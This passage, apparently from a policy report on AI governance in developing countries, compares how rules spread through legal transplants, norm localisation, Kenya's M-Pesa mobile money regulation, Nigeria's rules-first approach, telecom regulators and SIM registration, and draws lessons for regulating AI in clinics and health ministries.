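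Unreceptive transplants scored about three points lower on the index, or 70 per cent of a standard deviation (a measure of how widely scores are spread), after allowing for the family of law a country had received and its membership of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Receptive transplants did no worse than countries that had made their own law. The family of law mattered less. French law was associated with scores 48 per cent of a standard deviation lower, while English, German and Scandinavian law did about equally well. With a different set of scores from 1997–98, unreceptive transplants scored 87 per cent of a standard deviation lower.

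The result depends on the researchers' judgement in sorting the countries, though it held when they re-sorted the doubtful cases. A larger problem for policy advice is that they count Australia and Canada as receptive. Those countries did so well because British settlers who already knew English law took the land and the government from the people living there, so another country could not adopt their receptiveness as a policy. The comparison also covers whole legal systems over a century or more, and a single AI law might do better or worse.

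The paper's histories of Colombia and Japan are more useful. Colombia copied Spain's commercial code of 1829 almost blindly and dropped a requirement for state approval of new corporations, apparently without considering the consequences. At the end of the century it copied Chile's code, which brought the requirement back after most other countries had relaxed it. Japan did extensive comparative research first. It drafted its civil code on French lines, then changed to a German model and left room for local custom. Berkowitz and colleagues cautiously advise countries to borrow from a country with a similar legal heritage, or else to spend heavily on legal information and training before adopting the law. This advice is hard to follow for AI, because people are already using chatbots while judges are still being trained.

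### Whose norms?

If receptiveness matters, it also matters who writes the norms. LaForge (2024), in *The Dangers of Imposing Global North Approaches to AI Governance*, reports a count of nearly 500 AI policies, standards and guidelines from 2011 to 2023. Two-thirds came from the United States, Europe or China, and 7 per cent from Latin America and Africa. He argues that countries with advanced AI industries worry mainly about misuse, such as weapons, disinformation or loss of control, while developing countries worry more about "missed use", the loss of AI's potential benefits for farming, health and schools. He fears that a licensing regime or monitoring body that suits Brussels or Beijing could stifle start-ups in Nairobi and create human rights risks there.

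The law scholars Kinfe Yilma and Grace Mutung'u, in allAfrica's *AI Regulation in Africa* (2026), have a related worry about Kenya's and Ethiopia's AI bills, which adopt the EU's approach of regulating systems by risk level. Many African countries already have data protection laws that nobody enforces, because the oversight body doesn't exist or has too little money. They write that AI rules shouldn't come from a "compulsion to signal regulatory modernity".

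The reply to the charge of imposition is that some harms are the same everywhere. An infant who gets ten times the right dose is in as much danger in Lilongwe as in Lyon, and Iluobe and Selvan found that disinformation and misuse of surveillance are already present in Africa. The critics mostly agree. LaForge doesn't want the world to ignore misuse, and Yilma and Mutung'u think that Africa needs AI legislation. They disagree about which risks come first, who decides, and how much a rule costs the people who have to follow it. The charge is strong against a costly licensing scheme that protects large foreign companies from small local ones, but weak against an inexpensive dosing test that protects local patients.

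A government can freely choose a foreign text, so the count of 500 documents doesn't show that norms were imposed either. Elif Davutoğlu, in *US assertiveness, China’s globalism, and the emerging AI governance race*, describes Washington and Beijing as competing for legitimacy with rival plans for AI. That competition may give smaller states some choice.

In *How Ideas Spread*, Acharya (2004) argues that most contests between global norms and local beliefs end in what he calls localisation, in which local actors change the foreign norm until it fits what people there already believe and do. They may prune the parts that don't fit and graft the rest on to an existing local norm. He criticises the many scholars who treated diffusion as teaching good global norms to replace bad local beliefs, because local beliefs often belong to a legitimate order of their own.

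He expects this to happen when several conditions hold. Local norms are strong, but people find them inadequate for some new problem. Credible local people argue for the foreign idea, and their audience doesn't see them as agents of outsiders. Part of the idea can be attached to an existing practice, and borrowing it raises the standing of local institutions.

His evidence comes from the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) in the 1990s. Its members accepted a reworked version of a European idea, common security, which led them to hold formal security talks and form the core of a new security body for the wider region. They largely rejected a proposal for "flexible engagement", which had roots in Western ideas of humanitarian intervention and would have weakened their rule against interfering in each other's internal affairs. That proposal produced only some weak policy instruments.

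In AI, localisation might start with a nurse who already reviews the work of village health workers every month. The ministry could add ten chatbot conversations to that review. This would meet the foreign norm of human oversight without creating a new agency or using the term "human oversight". Cai and Guan list localisation among four ways poorer states can gain room to act, and describe these states' influence as "limited but meaningful agency". They add that a country gains more from being able to evaluate models and control what it buys than from signing declarations.

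Pruning can also remove the part of a norm that protects people. ASEAN's members turned down the idea that would have let outsiders question how governments behaved at home. By analogy, a government might keep the AI rules that bind foreign companies and cut those that limit its own police.

### What each route should produce

A country that leapfrogs may get safety practices along with the tool, rules it lacks the capacity to enforce, or the tool alone. The likely outcome depends on the route.

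| Route | Expected outcome | Evidence that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Coercion | Rules without capacity, unless the outside party keeps checking | Inspections that continue long after the loan or trade deal is settled |
| Competition | The tool alone, except in firms that sell to strict markets | Rival countries tightening their rules one after another |
| Learning | Safety practices, but some time after the tool | Many governments requiring tests before any serious accident anywhere |
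| Emulation | Rules without capacity | A regulator that soon uses its copied law to stop a system |
| Norm built into the product | Safety practices with the tool, but only those that the maker carries out | An imported model that is less safe abroad than at home in the same language |

Welfare treaties are an earlier example of emulation. Simmons and colleagues cite a study by Strang and Chang of such treaties from the International Labour Organization, the UN agency for work. Many countries ratified the treaties, but welfare spending rose afterwards only in the developed ones. Simmons and colleagues attribute this to the strength of international norms, which lead governments to sign up to what they can't afford, rather than to bad faith.

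Localisation can change the outcome whenever a norm arrives through a government. A rule that a government copied or was coerced into adopting is more likely to be followed if an existing office already does something similar, like the nurse's monthly review. Without such an office, the rule will probably not be followed, however well its drafters adapted the wording.

The prediction is most favourable for built-in norms, but it covers only the model. A provider can train a chatbot to send people with chest pain to a nurse, but can't ensure that the clinic has a nurse on duty. For an open-weight model, the prediction holds only until somebody fine-tunes the model.

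## Can rules come after a technology has already spread? The case of mobile money

The phone company Safaricom launched its mobile money service, M-Pesa, in Kenya in 2007, and the service had passed 8.5 million customers by the end of 2009. Kenya's parliament passed a law on payment services in 2011, and detailed regulations followed in 2014.

Kenya was less careless than the dates make it look, because customers' money was protected from the first day. The Central Bank of Kenya set conditions before the launch and monitored the service afterwards. The two fullest accounts come from people close to the decision. *Enabling mobile money transfer* (Alliance for Financial Inclusion, 2010) is a case study that a network of developing countries' central banks prepared with the Kenyan central bank's help. *A Digital Financial Services Revolution in Kenya* (Ndung'u, 2021) is by Njuguna Ndung'u, who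 became the bank's governor in the month of the launch. Both largely defend what the bank did, so the details that reflect badly on it are easier to believe.

### A letter instead of a licence

In 2006, 19 per cent of Kenyans had a bank account. People who sent money home usually gave it to a relative, a friend or a bus company. With M-Pesa, a worker in Nairobi hands cash to an agent, often a shop that sells phone credit, and the agent puts the same amount of electronic money, or e-money, on her phone. She sends it by text message to her mother, who collects cash from an agent near her village.

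Safaricom took this plan to the central bank in August 2006, and the bank's lawyers had to decide whether it was banking. Under Kenyan law, a bank takes deposits and lends or invests them. The lawyers concluded that M-Pesa was not banking, because Safaricom would not lend customers' money or pay or earn interest on it. That left the central bank without a clear power to regulate it. Since 2003 the central bank had had a general duty to promote safe payment systems, but nobody had tested whether this covered a phone company, and a bill to settle the matter was a low priority for parliament.

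Kenya's central bank was content to let M-Pesa start and to apply the new law once it passed, but Safaricom, backed by its British shareholder Vodafone, wanted something firmer. In February 2007 the acting governor sent Safaricom a short letter of no objection, meaning that the regulator would not stand in the way. The bank set four conditions: Safaricom had to protect customers against fraud, loss of money and loss of privacy; guard against money laundering; keep records that regulators could ask to see; and obey existing laws in its dealings with agents and customers. The bank also wanted monthly figures.

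### What each safeguard was for

The most important safeguard was a trust account, a bank account whose trustees hold the money on customers' behalf. Safaricom could not touch it. Suppose a shopkeeper who wants to become an agent pays 50,000 Kenyan shillings (KSh) into the trust account and receives 50,000 in e-money. A customer then gives him 1,000 in cash, and he sends 1,000 of his e-money to her phone. He now has 49,000 in e-money and 1,000 in cash, she has 1,000 in e-money, and the trust account still holds 50,000. Safaricom took its fees in e-money too, so at any moment

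money in the trust account = customers' e-money + agents' e-money + Safaricom's e-money

A supervisor can check this by comparing a bank statement with the total on Safaricom's system. If the bank balance is smaller, some money is missing.

The other safeguards dealt with different risks, and each left something open.

| What could go wrong | Safeguard | What it left open |
|---|---|---|
| Safaricom spends or lends customers' money | Trust account | The bank holding the account could fail |
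| An agent takes on debts he can't pay | Agents buy their e-money in advance | Agents can run out of cash, a common complaint |
| Criminals use M-Pesa to launder money | Identity checks, limits on payments, monitoring for suspicious ones | Small frauds against customers |
| The system breaks down or someone breaks in | Encryption, live backup, a technical review | The firm that reviewed the system had also developed it |
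| M-Pesa grows so large that its failure disrupts all payments | Limits on payments and balances | Pressure to raise the limits as use grows |

Nobody could send more than KSh 35,000 at once, about $450 at the time. The Alliance for Financial Inclusion describes a second limit, of KSh 50,000, as the most a customer could send in a day, while Ndung'u describes it as the most a phone could hold. Either way, the limits kept the total value of M-Pesa payments small even when millions of people used it. In 2008 it carried 63 million payments but less than 1 per cent of the value that passed through Kenya's main payment systems. The central bank could learn slowly because so little money was at stake.

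Kenya had also learned from a mistake in the 1980s, when the government let lightly regulated finance companies open in the hope that they would serve the poor. Many collapsed, and poor people lost their savings. The trust arrangement let the central bank use its experience supervising commercial banks to control mobile money, which it didn't yet know how to supervise.

One safety practice came from abroad, much as an AI model comes with its provider's safety training. Kenya had not yet passed its law against money laundering, so Safaricom followed Vodafone's policy on it and trained its agents to do the same.

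### The overnight audit

By late 2008 M-Pesa had more than four million customers, and the commercial banks were complaining that Safaricom was doing a bank's work without following banking rules. In December the acting finance minister, John Michuki, said publicly that he didn't know whether M-Pesa would end well, and told the central bank to audit it.

According to Ndung'u, the document that the bank and Safaricom wrote overnight was "not an audit but a report to vindicate the success". The minister liked it and put his name to a press release that called it an audit, and newspapers announced that the regulator had given M-Pesa a clean bill of health. The press release also stated that the bank had received no report of loss or fraud, but a survey of more than 3,000 customers, which the bank had commissioned that September, had found occasional attempts at fraud. More than 80 per cent of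 users in the survey were happy with the service.

A report that a company helps write about itself in one night is poor evidence that the company is safe. Still, the dispute improved supervision. The central bank began to ask how Safaricom handled complaints and how long money stayed on people's phones, to find out whether customers were using M-Pesa as a savings account. In August 2008 the average customer had KSh 203 in the system, less than $3, so most people were sending money rather than storing it.

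Ndung'u compares what came next to reverse engineering. Officials based their guidelines on how M-Pesa already worked, and the 2014 regulations then adopted the rules for the trust account. In March 2014, 12.5 million active customers moved KSh 192.6 billion, according to *Enabling Mobile Money Policies in Kenya* (di Castri, Gidvani and Muthiora, 2014). The law's main effect was to turn an arrangement with one company into a duty for every payment provider.

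### Test and learn

In the method now called "test and learn", a regulator lets a new service start under conditions, studies it, and writes general rules afterwards. This works only if the regulator can see what is happening and act on it. In Kenya, officials knew who ran the service and received monthly figures on payments, balances and inactive accounts. They could also intervene without closing the service, because Safaricom asked for approval before each extension, such as school fees or salary payments, and the central bank supervised the bank that held the money.

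A regulator's power to intervene weakens with time. In June 2007, when M-Pesa had 175,000 customers, the central bank could have stopped it with little harm. Eighteen months later, stopping it would have cut off millions of people from a service that many families depended on, so the most important conditions had to be in place at the start.

Ezechukwu (2021) argues in *Regulating Innovation for Financial Inclusion* that the approach suits a regulator dealing with a few firms, because each new applicant takes staff time and officials may not treat them all alike. In Kenya the second phone company, Zain, complained that the central bank was delaying its rival service while M-Pesa grew. Ezechukwu thinks the approach helped make Safaricom dominant. By June 2020, M-Pesa had 30.2 million of Kenya's 30.5 million active mobile money subscriptions.

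Other countries borrowed the method. Tanzania also used letters of no objection, with a trust account behind every phone company's e-money, according to *Tanzania Enabling Mobile Money Policies*, a study by the GSMA, the mobile operators' trade association. Kenya still issues such letters and has extended the practice to virtual assets such as cryptocurrencies, according to Chambers' *Fintech 2026* (2026), a guide for lawyers.

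### Rules first in Nigeria

Nigeria wrote its rules before the service spread. In 2009 its central bank published a framework that let banks and other approved companies offer mobile payments. It excluded phone companies because, it said, they had no experience of financial regulation and might endanger the financial system. By 2014 the central bank had licensed 21 operators, but many of the non-bank operators never opened because they couldn't afford to build a network of agents. The phone companies already had shops and airtime sellers all over the country but were only allowed to supply the signal. In a 2016 survey that Ezechukwu cites, 98.7 per cent of Nigerians had never registered for or used mobile money.

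The central bank changed its policy in 2018 and let phone companies apply, through subsidiaries, to run a limited kind of bank. Ghana had made a similar change in 2015. Ghana's earlier rules required at least three banks to take part in any mobile money service, so no single bank had much reason to invest in a service it had to share.

Recent growth in Nigeria's mobile money market complicates the claim that the country failed because it shut out the phone companies. National Daily's *Mobile money fuels record growth in formal savings across developing economies* reports that Nigerian mobile money operators handled ₦71.5 trillion in 2024, up 53.4 per cent in a year. It names OPay, PalmPay and Paga as the firms behind the growth, and none of them is a phone company. The ban probably delayed the market by years rather than preventing it, but the delay hurt people without bank accounts.

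### Why some schemes took off

The best-known comparison across countries, *An Empirical Examination of Why Mobile Money Schemes Ignite* (Evans and Pirchio, 2015), covers 22 developing countries, 14 of them in Africa, chosen so that successes and failures would be roughly equal in number. Evans and Pirchio judged each country by the share of people with accounts, the share who used them, and the value of payments relative to the size of the economy. Mobile money had grown explosively in eight countries, grown slowly in three, and failed to take off in eight. They couldn't yet judge the other three.

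The main finding concerns how heavily a country regulated. Heavy regulation mostly meant requiring banks to lead mobile money services, often along with strict identity checks and limits on who could be an agent.

| | Explosive growth | Failed to take off |
|---|---|---|
| Lighter rules | 7 | 1 |
| Heavier rules | 1 | 7 |

If rules and results were unrelated, a split at least this uneven would occur only about once in a hundred times. Chance is therefore a poor explanation, but the rules may not be the cause. The countries where mobile money succeeded were also poorer, with a median income per person of $1,007, compared with $2,296 where it failed. Where roads and banks are bad, people have more use for mobile money, and a government may regulate lightly because it has little to lose. Evans and Pirchio say their data can't separate these explanations. They also classified the countries by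 judgement, from patchy figures.

The text of a rule doesn't by itself determine how widely mobile money spreads. Côte d'Ivoire and Burkina Faso share a central bank and therefore the same e-money regulation. In Côte d'Ivoire, 55 per cent of adults had registered after five years. The one scheme in Burkina Faso with published figures had reached less than 1 per cent after two years, though information there was limited.

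Larger studies agree with Evans and Pirchio's, though they also leave cause and effect uncertain. Gutierrez and Singh, in *What Regulatory Frameworks Are More Conducive to Mobile Banking?*, used survey answers from about 37,000 people in 35 countries and found more use of mobile banking where the rules supported it. However, Pelletier, Khavul and Estrin, in *Innovations in emerging markets*, followed 90 countries from 2000 to 2015 and found that mobile money did more for the wider economy when banks provided it, since they can also offer loans and other services. Phone companies were more likely than banks to launch it first where legal rights were weak.

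All these studies measure use or economic effects, so a regulator can't use them to find out how many customers lost money. "Light" rules can still include safeguards. For example, most of the successful countries required a bank to hold real money equal to all the e-money in circulation.

### How the rules travelled

Kenya's approach spread largely from one developing country to another. *Mobile Money Regulation* (2011) describes an exchange of knowledge among such countries in which the traditional centres of financial regulation did not dictate the rules. The Alliance for Financial Inclusion organised much of this exchange. Its members are central banks and other policymaking bodies in developing countries, and it brings officials together, publishes case studies and gives grants. Although the rules did not come from rich countries, the Gates Foundation funded the alliance and the German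 government's development agency administered it. At a 2011 meeting in Mexico, members publicly committed to reaching people without bank accounts, and Nigeria's commitment led to a national strategy the following year.

Mobile money policy looks more like learning than most AI policy does, because officials had a working case to study and could question the people who had run it. Gerald Nyaoma, the Kenyan official who oversaw M-Pesa, set out the central bank's approach at a workshop in Lagos in January 2010 (Nyaoma 2010, *Mobile Payments Regulatory Framework Perspectives in Kenya*). Nigeria still kept its ban on phone companies offering mobile money for another eight years. Good information was available to Nigerian officials, but those who feared for the stability of the banks had reasons to discount it.

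Evans and Pirchio suspect that phone companies also helped mobile money's success spread from Kenya, because the same few groups, such as Airtel and MTN, ran services in several African countries and brought their experience with them.

The GSMA has tried to measure how good each country's mobile money rules are. An early attempt, *Mobilising Money Through Enabling Regulation*, scored countries on openness (roughly, whether the rules let new providers in) and certainty (whether providers could tell what the rules were). Muthiora (2018) describes a later version in *Introducing the Mobile Money Regulatory Index* and writes that enabling regulation is an important predictor of success. The GSMA's *What factors predict success for mobile money?* introduces the study he draws on, which the GSMA carried out with Harvard Business School.

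Such scores help companies decide where to invest. They are weaker evidence about safety, because they come from the industry that the rules govern and start from written policies and laws. A country could have an excellent rule about trust accounts without anyone checking the bank statements.

### Did the safeguards cause the success?

*AI safety and security can enable innovation in Global Majority countries* (Wiaterek, Perlo and Adan, 2025) argues that M-Pesa's institutional backing and robust security reassured users and made widespread adoption possible, and offers this as a lesson for AI. *Trends in Telecommunication Reform 2016* (ITU, 2016) also links M-Pesa's success to checks before the launch and minimum standards that promoted trust.

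Public trust in the safeguards doesn't explain M-Pesa's early growth well. M-Pesa had about four million customers before the government publicly vouched for it in January 2009, and until then few of them can have known how their money was protected. Ndung'u writes that the advertising was all about sending money home and never mentioned the bank that held the trust account. The central bank, Safaricom and the partner bank knew about the safeguards "behind the scenes". The central bank's reputation can't have helped much either. Ndung'u admits that the public was suspicious of it after the collapses of earlier years.

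He also attributes the growth to a familiar company, heavy advertising, agents who were easy to find, and customers who already sent each other phone credit as a kind of money. Evans and Pirchio's list of successes includes Somaliland, where the authorities required no special licence and enforced almost nothing. People can therefore take up mobile money without strong public safeguards, at least where the alternative is sending cash with a bus driver.

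Customers could see some of the security. They entered a secret number to approve a payment, and both sides received a text message confirming it, which must have reassured people who had just handed over cash. The hidden safeguards probably served a different purpose. They gave the central bank grounds to let M-Pesa start and an answer when a minister attacked it. After the press release, Standard Chartered became the second bank to hold trust money, and other banks linked their accounts to M-Pesa. The safeguards may also have prevented a loss big enough to frighten everyone away, although nobody can prove this.

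For AI, this makes the argument narrower than the one in Wiaterek et al. A health ministry can expect good testing to help a clinic's chatbot stay in use after its first scandal, but not to bring patients to it.

### What the letter did not cover

The trust account protects customers from Safaricom but not from fraud by other customers. In a common fraud, a stranger sends a fake M-Pesa confirmation message, then calls to say he sent the money by mistake and asks for it back. The victim approves the payment with her own PIN. The system's totals still agree, so a supervisor who checks only the totals will see nothing wrong.

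Lending was a bigger gap in the rules. Once millions of people had e-money, companies could lend to them through phone apps. The first large product, M-Shwari, came from a supervised bank in 2012 and charged 7.5 per cent for a 30-day loan, which is about 91 per cent over a year without compounding. Within a few years, other companies were offering apps that lent their own or their investors' money. These companies took no deposits, so they weren't banks in Kenyan law, and the central bank had no power to license them. M-Pesa had also been allowed to start because it wasn't a bank, but the app lenders operated without the letter, conditions and monthly figures that had applied to M-Pesa.

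Nearly half of Kenya's digital borrowers had repaid a loan late and 12 per cent had defaulted, according to surveys published in 2018 by the Consultative Group to Assist the Poor, a research partnership at the World Bank. The consultancy MicroSave estimated in 2019 that 2.2 million Kenyans had fallen behind on digital loans taken between 2016 and 2018, and that about half of them owed less than $10. Even debts that small could put people on a credit blacklist. Some loan apps copied a borrower's contacts when she installed the app, and if she paid late, the lender would message her relatives or employer.

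Kenya's parliament gave the central bank power over digital lenders in December 2021, and licensing rules followed in March 2022, including a ban on using borrowers' contacts to shame them. By that September, 288 lenders had applied and the bank had licensed ten. Rules for M-Pesa had taken roughly as long, but its customers had some protection in the meantime, while the digital lenders' borrowers had very little. The Pathways Commission's *Regulating mobile money* (2019) described the understanding of how to regulate mobile money as still at an early stage.

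### Where AI differs

AI in a country that leapfrogs looks more like the lending apps than like M-Pesa. Safaricom was one well-known company with a telecoms licence to lose, and it asked the central bank for a decision. A clinic can set up a chatbot without approaching any official, so a health ministry willing to issue a letter of no objection might not know which clinics to send it to.

A ministry also has no equivalent of the trust account's two totals. Monthly figures from the clinic might show that its chatbot answered 10,000 messages, but not how many answers were wrong. Somebody who knows medicine has to read the answers to find that out. If one answer in a thousand is dangerous, a nurse who reads 100 at random has about a 10 per cent chance of finding one. To have a 95 per cent chance, she would have to read about 3,000.

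Payment limits and the trust account also made many losses small or repairable, since a company can pay back KSh 1,000. Some mistakes made with AI can't be undone, such as advice that leads to a child's overdose, and this is a reason to separate the uses of AI by whether a mistake can be put right. A ministry could reasonably let clinics try a chatbot that books appointments, study the complaints and write the rules later. Some governments are setting up regulatory sandboxes for AI based on the same idea. For a chatbot that advises on doses, the clinic could start by having a nurse approve every reply before a patient sees it and keep a record of the ones she changes.

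## Does copying a regulator copy what it does? The case of telecommunications

When Safaricom brought M-Pesa to Kenya's central bank, the bank already had lawyers, supervisors and forty years of experience. Most telecom regulators started with much less. In 1990 only 12 countries had a national telecom regulator. By the end of 2000 there were 101, according to ITU's *Final Report on Question 8/1* (2001). By the start of 2011 there were 158, covering more than 80 per cent of the world's markets, according to ITU's *Effective ICT regulation is critical to economic growth* (2011).

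A telecom regulator licenses phone companies, allocates radio frequencies and settles disputes, such as what one company may charge another to connect its calls. Many countries set one up within twenty years, using similar designs, so telecoms are a fairly good case for studying what carries over and what is lost when a country copies an institution.

### Why so many countries created one

Most developing countries nationalised their phone companies in the 1960s, and the service was poor. In 1981 Africa had 0.8 telephones per 100 people and Latin America had 5.5, against 83.7 in the United States. Wallsten's 1999 World Bank working paper, *An Empirical Analysis of Competition, Privatization, and Regulation in Telecommunications Markets*, describes the three reforms that advisers usually recommended: sell the state phone company, let competitors in, and create a regulator independent of the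 ministry. The regulator was needed to restrain the newly private company, which often kept its monopoly on landlines for some years, because a ministry could hardly do this fairly while the government still owned part of the company.

The World Bank had paid for cables and exchanges since the 1960s, and from the mid-1980s it also pressed governments to reform the whole telecommunications sector. Aid agencies increasingly required private ownership and competition in return for aid.

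In 1997, 69 members of the World Trade Organization (WTO), which sets rules for international trade, agreed to open their telecom markets. ITU counted 61 governments that also committed themselves, in whole or in part, to a short WTO text called the *Reference Paper*. It says little about regulators beyond requiring that they be "separate from, and not accountable to, any supplier of basic telecommunications services" and that their decisions be impartial.

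A commitment in a trade agreement has some force, because another member can bring a case. The United States largely won one against Mexico in 2004, over what Mexico's dominant phone company charged to connect calls from abroad. But governments bring such cases to protect their own companies, so they are unlikely to bring one over a regulator's shortage of inspectors.

Countries also imitated each other. *The Worldwide Diffusion of Market-Oriented Infrastructure Reform, 1977–1999* covers telecom and electricity reforms in up to 71 countries and territories. It finds that coercion, the example of other countries and competition with rivals all strongly influenced which countries reformed. Loans from the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund affected some parts of the reform package more than others, which is a problem because the parts depend on one another. A government that sells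 its phone company to satisfy a lender and leaves the regulator for later creates an unregulated private monopoly. Case studies that Wallsten cites found that some countries completed a sale in little more than a year, while their regulatory systems were still at an early stage.

### Independence in law and in practice

Digital Regulation Platform's *Regulatory independence* (2020) cites the Interstate Commerce Commission, which the US Congress created in 1887 to regulate railways, as a model of legal independence. The president chose its five commissioners, but the Senate had to approve them. Their terms ended in different years, so a new president could not replace them all at once. No more than three could belong to one party, none could have another job, and the president could dismiss them only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office".

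Telecom laws borrow some or all of these protections and often add a separate source of money. Each of them has a weak point.

| | What the law can provide | How others can get round it |
|---|---|---|
| Appointment | Two bodies share the choice, and terms end in different years | The law reserves a seat for the ministry or the industry |
| Removal | Dismissal only for listed reasons | The law is vague about the reasons, so members try to please whoever can dismiss them |
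| Budget | Fees from phone companies pay for the regulator | The government still approves the budget |
| Powers | The regulator decides which companies may enter the market | The ministry calls this "policy" and keeps the decision |

ITU concluded that complete independence from government is virtually impossible, because governments nearly everywhere approve the regulator's budget and appointments. It also borrowed a more practical test from the business journal *The McKinsey Quarterly*: whether the regulator has the power to dissent.

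Argentina had a telecom regulator, but the administration that governed from 1990 to 1999 intervened in it several times, each time removing all or most of the directors, according to ITU's *The rise of telecom regulators*. Elsewhere in the Americas, about 40 per cent of the countries that had adopted the Reference Paper still had a state stake in the phone company and had not yet set up the independent regulator that the paper required.

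Having no separate agency doesn't prove that regulation is bad, though. Japan and South Korea adopted the Reference Paper and left regulation with their ministries. After New Zealand opened its market in 1989, it had no telecom regulator and relied on its general competition authority and the courts. ITU thought this arrangement feasible only in a country with a highly developed legal system.

### How much difference did a separate regulator make?

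Wallsten collected figures for 30 African and Latin American countries from 1984 to 1997. His method allows for each country's lasting peculiarities and for worldwide trends, so it mostly compares a country with itself in other years. The main result, with his estimates filled in, is

landlines per 100 people = 0.25C − 1.45P + 1.24PR + 0.03R − 0.08CR + other factors

Here C is the number of mobile operators that the old phone company doesn't own. P is 1 once the government has sold at least part of that company, and 0 before. R is 1 once the country has a regulator outside the ministry's direct control. The other factors include income and population.

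If a country with no mobile competitors sells its phone company without creating a regulator, it has 1.45 fewer lines per 100 people than it would otherwise have had, about a third of the sample average of 4.45. If it also creates a regulator, the shortfall is only 0.18. If it creates a regulator but keeps the state monopoly, the regulator adds 0.03 lines, too small to distinguish from zero. Each mobile competitor is associated with about a quarter of a line more per 100 people, and having a regulator makes no detectable difference to that.

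The pattern is stronger for payphones, which poor people were more likely to use. Privatisation was associated with about 220 fewer payphones per million people where there was no separate regulator, and almost 650 more where there was one.

We can't tell from these figures whether the regulators themselves caused the improvements. R records only that an agency existed, and Wallsten thinks it mainly marks governments that were willing to reform. A government that set up a regulator may also have handled the sale more carefully. Causation may also run the other way, since governments are more likely to sell a phone company when its service is bad. Wallsten wanted data on each regulator's budget, staff, training and enforcement powers, but had none.

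*Regulatory governance in the Latin American telecommunications sector* scored 25 countries from 1980 to 2001 on matters such as autonomy, accountability and transparency, and found that most had reformed along the lines experts recommended. Scores like these are hard to trust. Estache, Goicoechea and Manacorda note that independence is largely subjective, and they repeat a warning from Wallsten's later work that regulators have reasons to report themselves as independent.

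The economists Miguel Montoya and Francesc Trillas tried to measure what governments actually did. For *The measurement of regulator independence in practice*, they wrote case histories of the regulators in 23 Latin American and Caribbean countries and turned them into two indices. Purely legal indices gave a partly distorted picture. *The degree of commitment to regulator independence* reports that they also appear to understate how much independence helped from 1990 to 2004. One would expect this if a legal index counts Argentina's regulator as independent while its directors are losing their posts.

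Regulators' independence in law and practice together was associated with more phone connections, but the effect was probably modest. *Independent regulators*, a later paper by the same economists, Trillas and Montoya, again found a modest effect. They tried to account for the possibility that more phone connections led to greater independence, but call their tools for this "far from perfect".

Trillas and Montoya (2011), in *Commitment and Regulatory Independence in Practice in Latin American and Caribbean Countries*, explain why the law does so little on its own. A company can't dig up its cables and leave, so once they are in the ground, the government is tempted to force prices down. An independent regulator is a promise not to do that. But a government that can break a promise about prices can also break a promise not to sack the regulator, so legal independence moves the problem without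 solving it.

### Safety that came with the equipment

Phones and transmitters came with some safety built in, however good or bad the local regulator was. Most countries require type approval, an official permission based on tests, before a company may sell a new model. The tests check, for example, how much a phone's radio waves heat the user's head, whether the charger can give a shock, and whether the signal strays into other frequencies. Many states accept a test report from a foreign laboratory, or a certificate from the United States or the European Union, and check little more than the paperwork. Others pay outside laboratories to test for them, as ITU noted in 2001.

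Copying saves a small regulator a lot of work. Around 2000 the American regulator had more than 2,000 employees, while the new one in Burkina Faso had 50. If those 50 had built a radio laboratory, they would mostly have repeated measurements that engineers elsewhere had already made, since a phone heats the head the same way in Ouagadougou as in Paris. Using work done elsewhere in this way is called reliance, and medicines regulators have since developed it into a formal method.

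Relying on a foreign certificate works less well when the danger depends on local conditions. American rules let cordless phones, sensors and similar devices use frequencies from 902 to 928 megahertz without a licence. In Africa and Europe, mobile phones transmit to masts on part of that range, so a device with a valid American certificate can interfere with phone calls in Accra. A certificate also covers only the model tested, under the conditions of the test, so it offers no protection against counterfeits, or against a charger that is safe on a steady electricity supply but fails on one with frequent surges.

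Network security is the largest omission. Type approval was developed to deal with radio waves and electric shocks, and Europe's rules for radio equipment did not require internet-connected devices to protect networks and personal data until August 2025. Even secure equipment can be insecure in use, and a certificate for a mobile mast doesn't show who holds the passwords, whether the operator installs updates, or which foreign engineers can log in from abroad. To find out, a regulator needs staff who can repeatedly inspect a working network.

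### SIM registration

Compulsory SIM registration requires anyone buying a SIM card, the chip that gives a phone its number, to prove who they are. The phone company keeps the details for the authorities to consult. The first African countries adopted the rule in 2006. By October 2012, at least 48 of the continent's 54 countries required registration or were preparing to, by researcher Kevin Donovan's count, reported in ITWeb Africa's *SIM registrations hold back African mobile phone take-up*. By February 2019, 50 African countries had the rule, according to Privacy International's *Africa*.

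Governments said they required SIM registration for security. According to the Institute for Security Studies' *Mandatory Registration of SIM Cards*, Kenya's ministry of internal security argued that people had used anonymous text messages to incite violence after the 2007 election and that the police couldn't trace them. *The rise of African SIM registration* (Donovan and Martin, 2014) found little or no public debate about the wider effects of registration.

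Laws to protect the data collected through SIM registration came much later. South Africa's registration rule took effect in July 2009, and the main parts of its data protection law in July 2020. Tanzania passed a registration law in 2010 and a data protection law in 2022. *Mandatory SIM registration*, by the mobile operators' association GSMA, reported that at least half of the countries with compulsory registration had no privacy or data protection law. By 2021, 37 per cent had no comprehensive privacy or data protection framework, according to GSMA's *Access to Mobile Services and Proof of Identity 2021*.

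The gap did harm. In 2020 the Tanzanian comedian Idris Sultan posted a video of himself laughing at an old photograph of the president in an oversized suit. Prosecutors charged him with failing to register a SIM card that had belonged to someone else. Privacy International's *Timeline of SIM Card Registration Laws* lists this case, another from Tanzania, and an August 2022 leak that exposed 1.3 billion Indonesian registration records. Indonesia had no general data protection law at the time.

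Registration can also cut people off from phone service, because many poor people have no official identity document. Some use a SIM registered in a relative's name, which puts both people at risk. Kenyan and Tanzanian users in *User Experiences with Third-Party SIM Cards and ID Registration in Kenya (2023)* still overwhelmingly supported registration. They thought it made fraudsters easier to trace, a reasonable hope in countries where strangers try to trick people out of their mobile money.

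### Did registration reduce crime?

Nigeria is the hardest test because it went further than most countries. From December 2020 it required people to link each SIM to their national identity number, and it blocked the lines of those who didn't. According to HumAngle's *Assessing Nigeria's Digital Battle Against Insecurity Through NIN-SIM Linkage*, the regulator reported that the share of SIMs linked rose from 69.7 per cent in January 2024 to 96 per cent, or 153 million, that August.

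Kidnappers, who usually phone the family to demand a ransom, continued to operate. SBM Intelligence, a Nigerian research firm, recorded 3,620 people abducted between July 2022 and June 2023, and 7,568 in the following twelve months. Kidnapping has many causes, so linkage may have prevented some abductions, but not enough to stop the total from rising.

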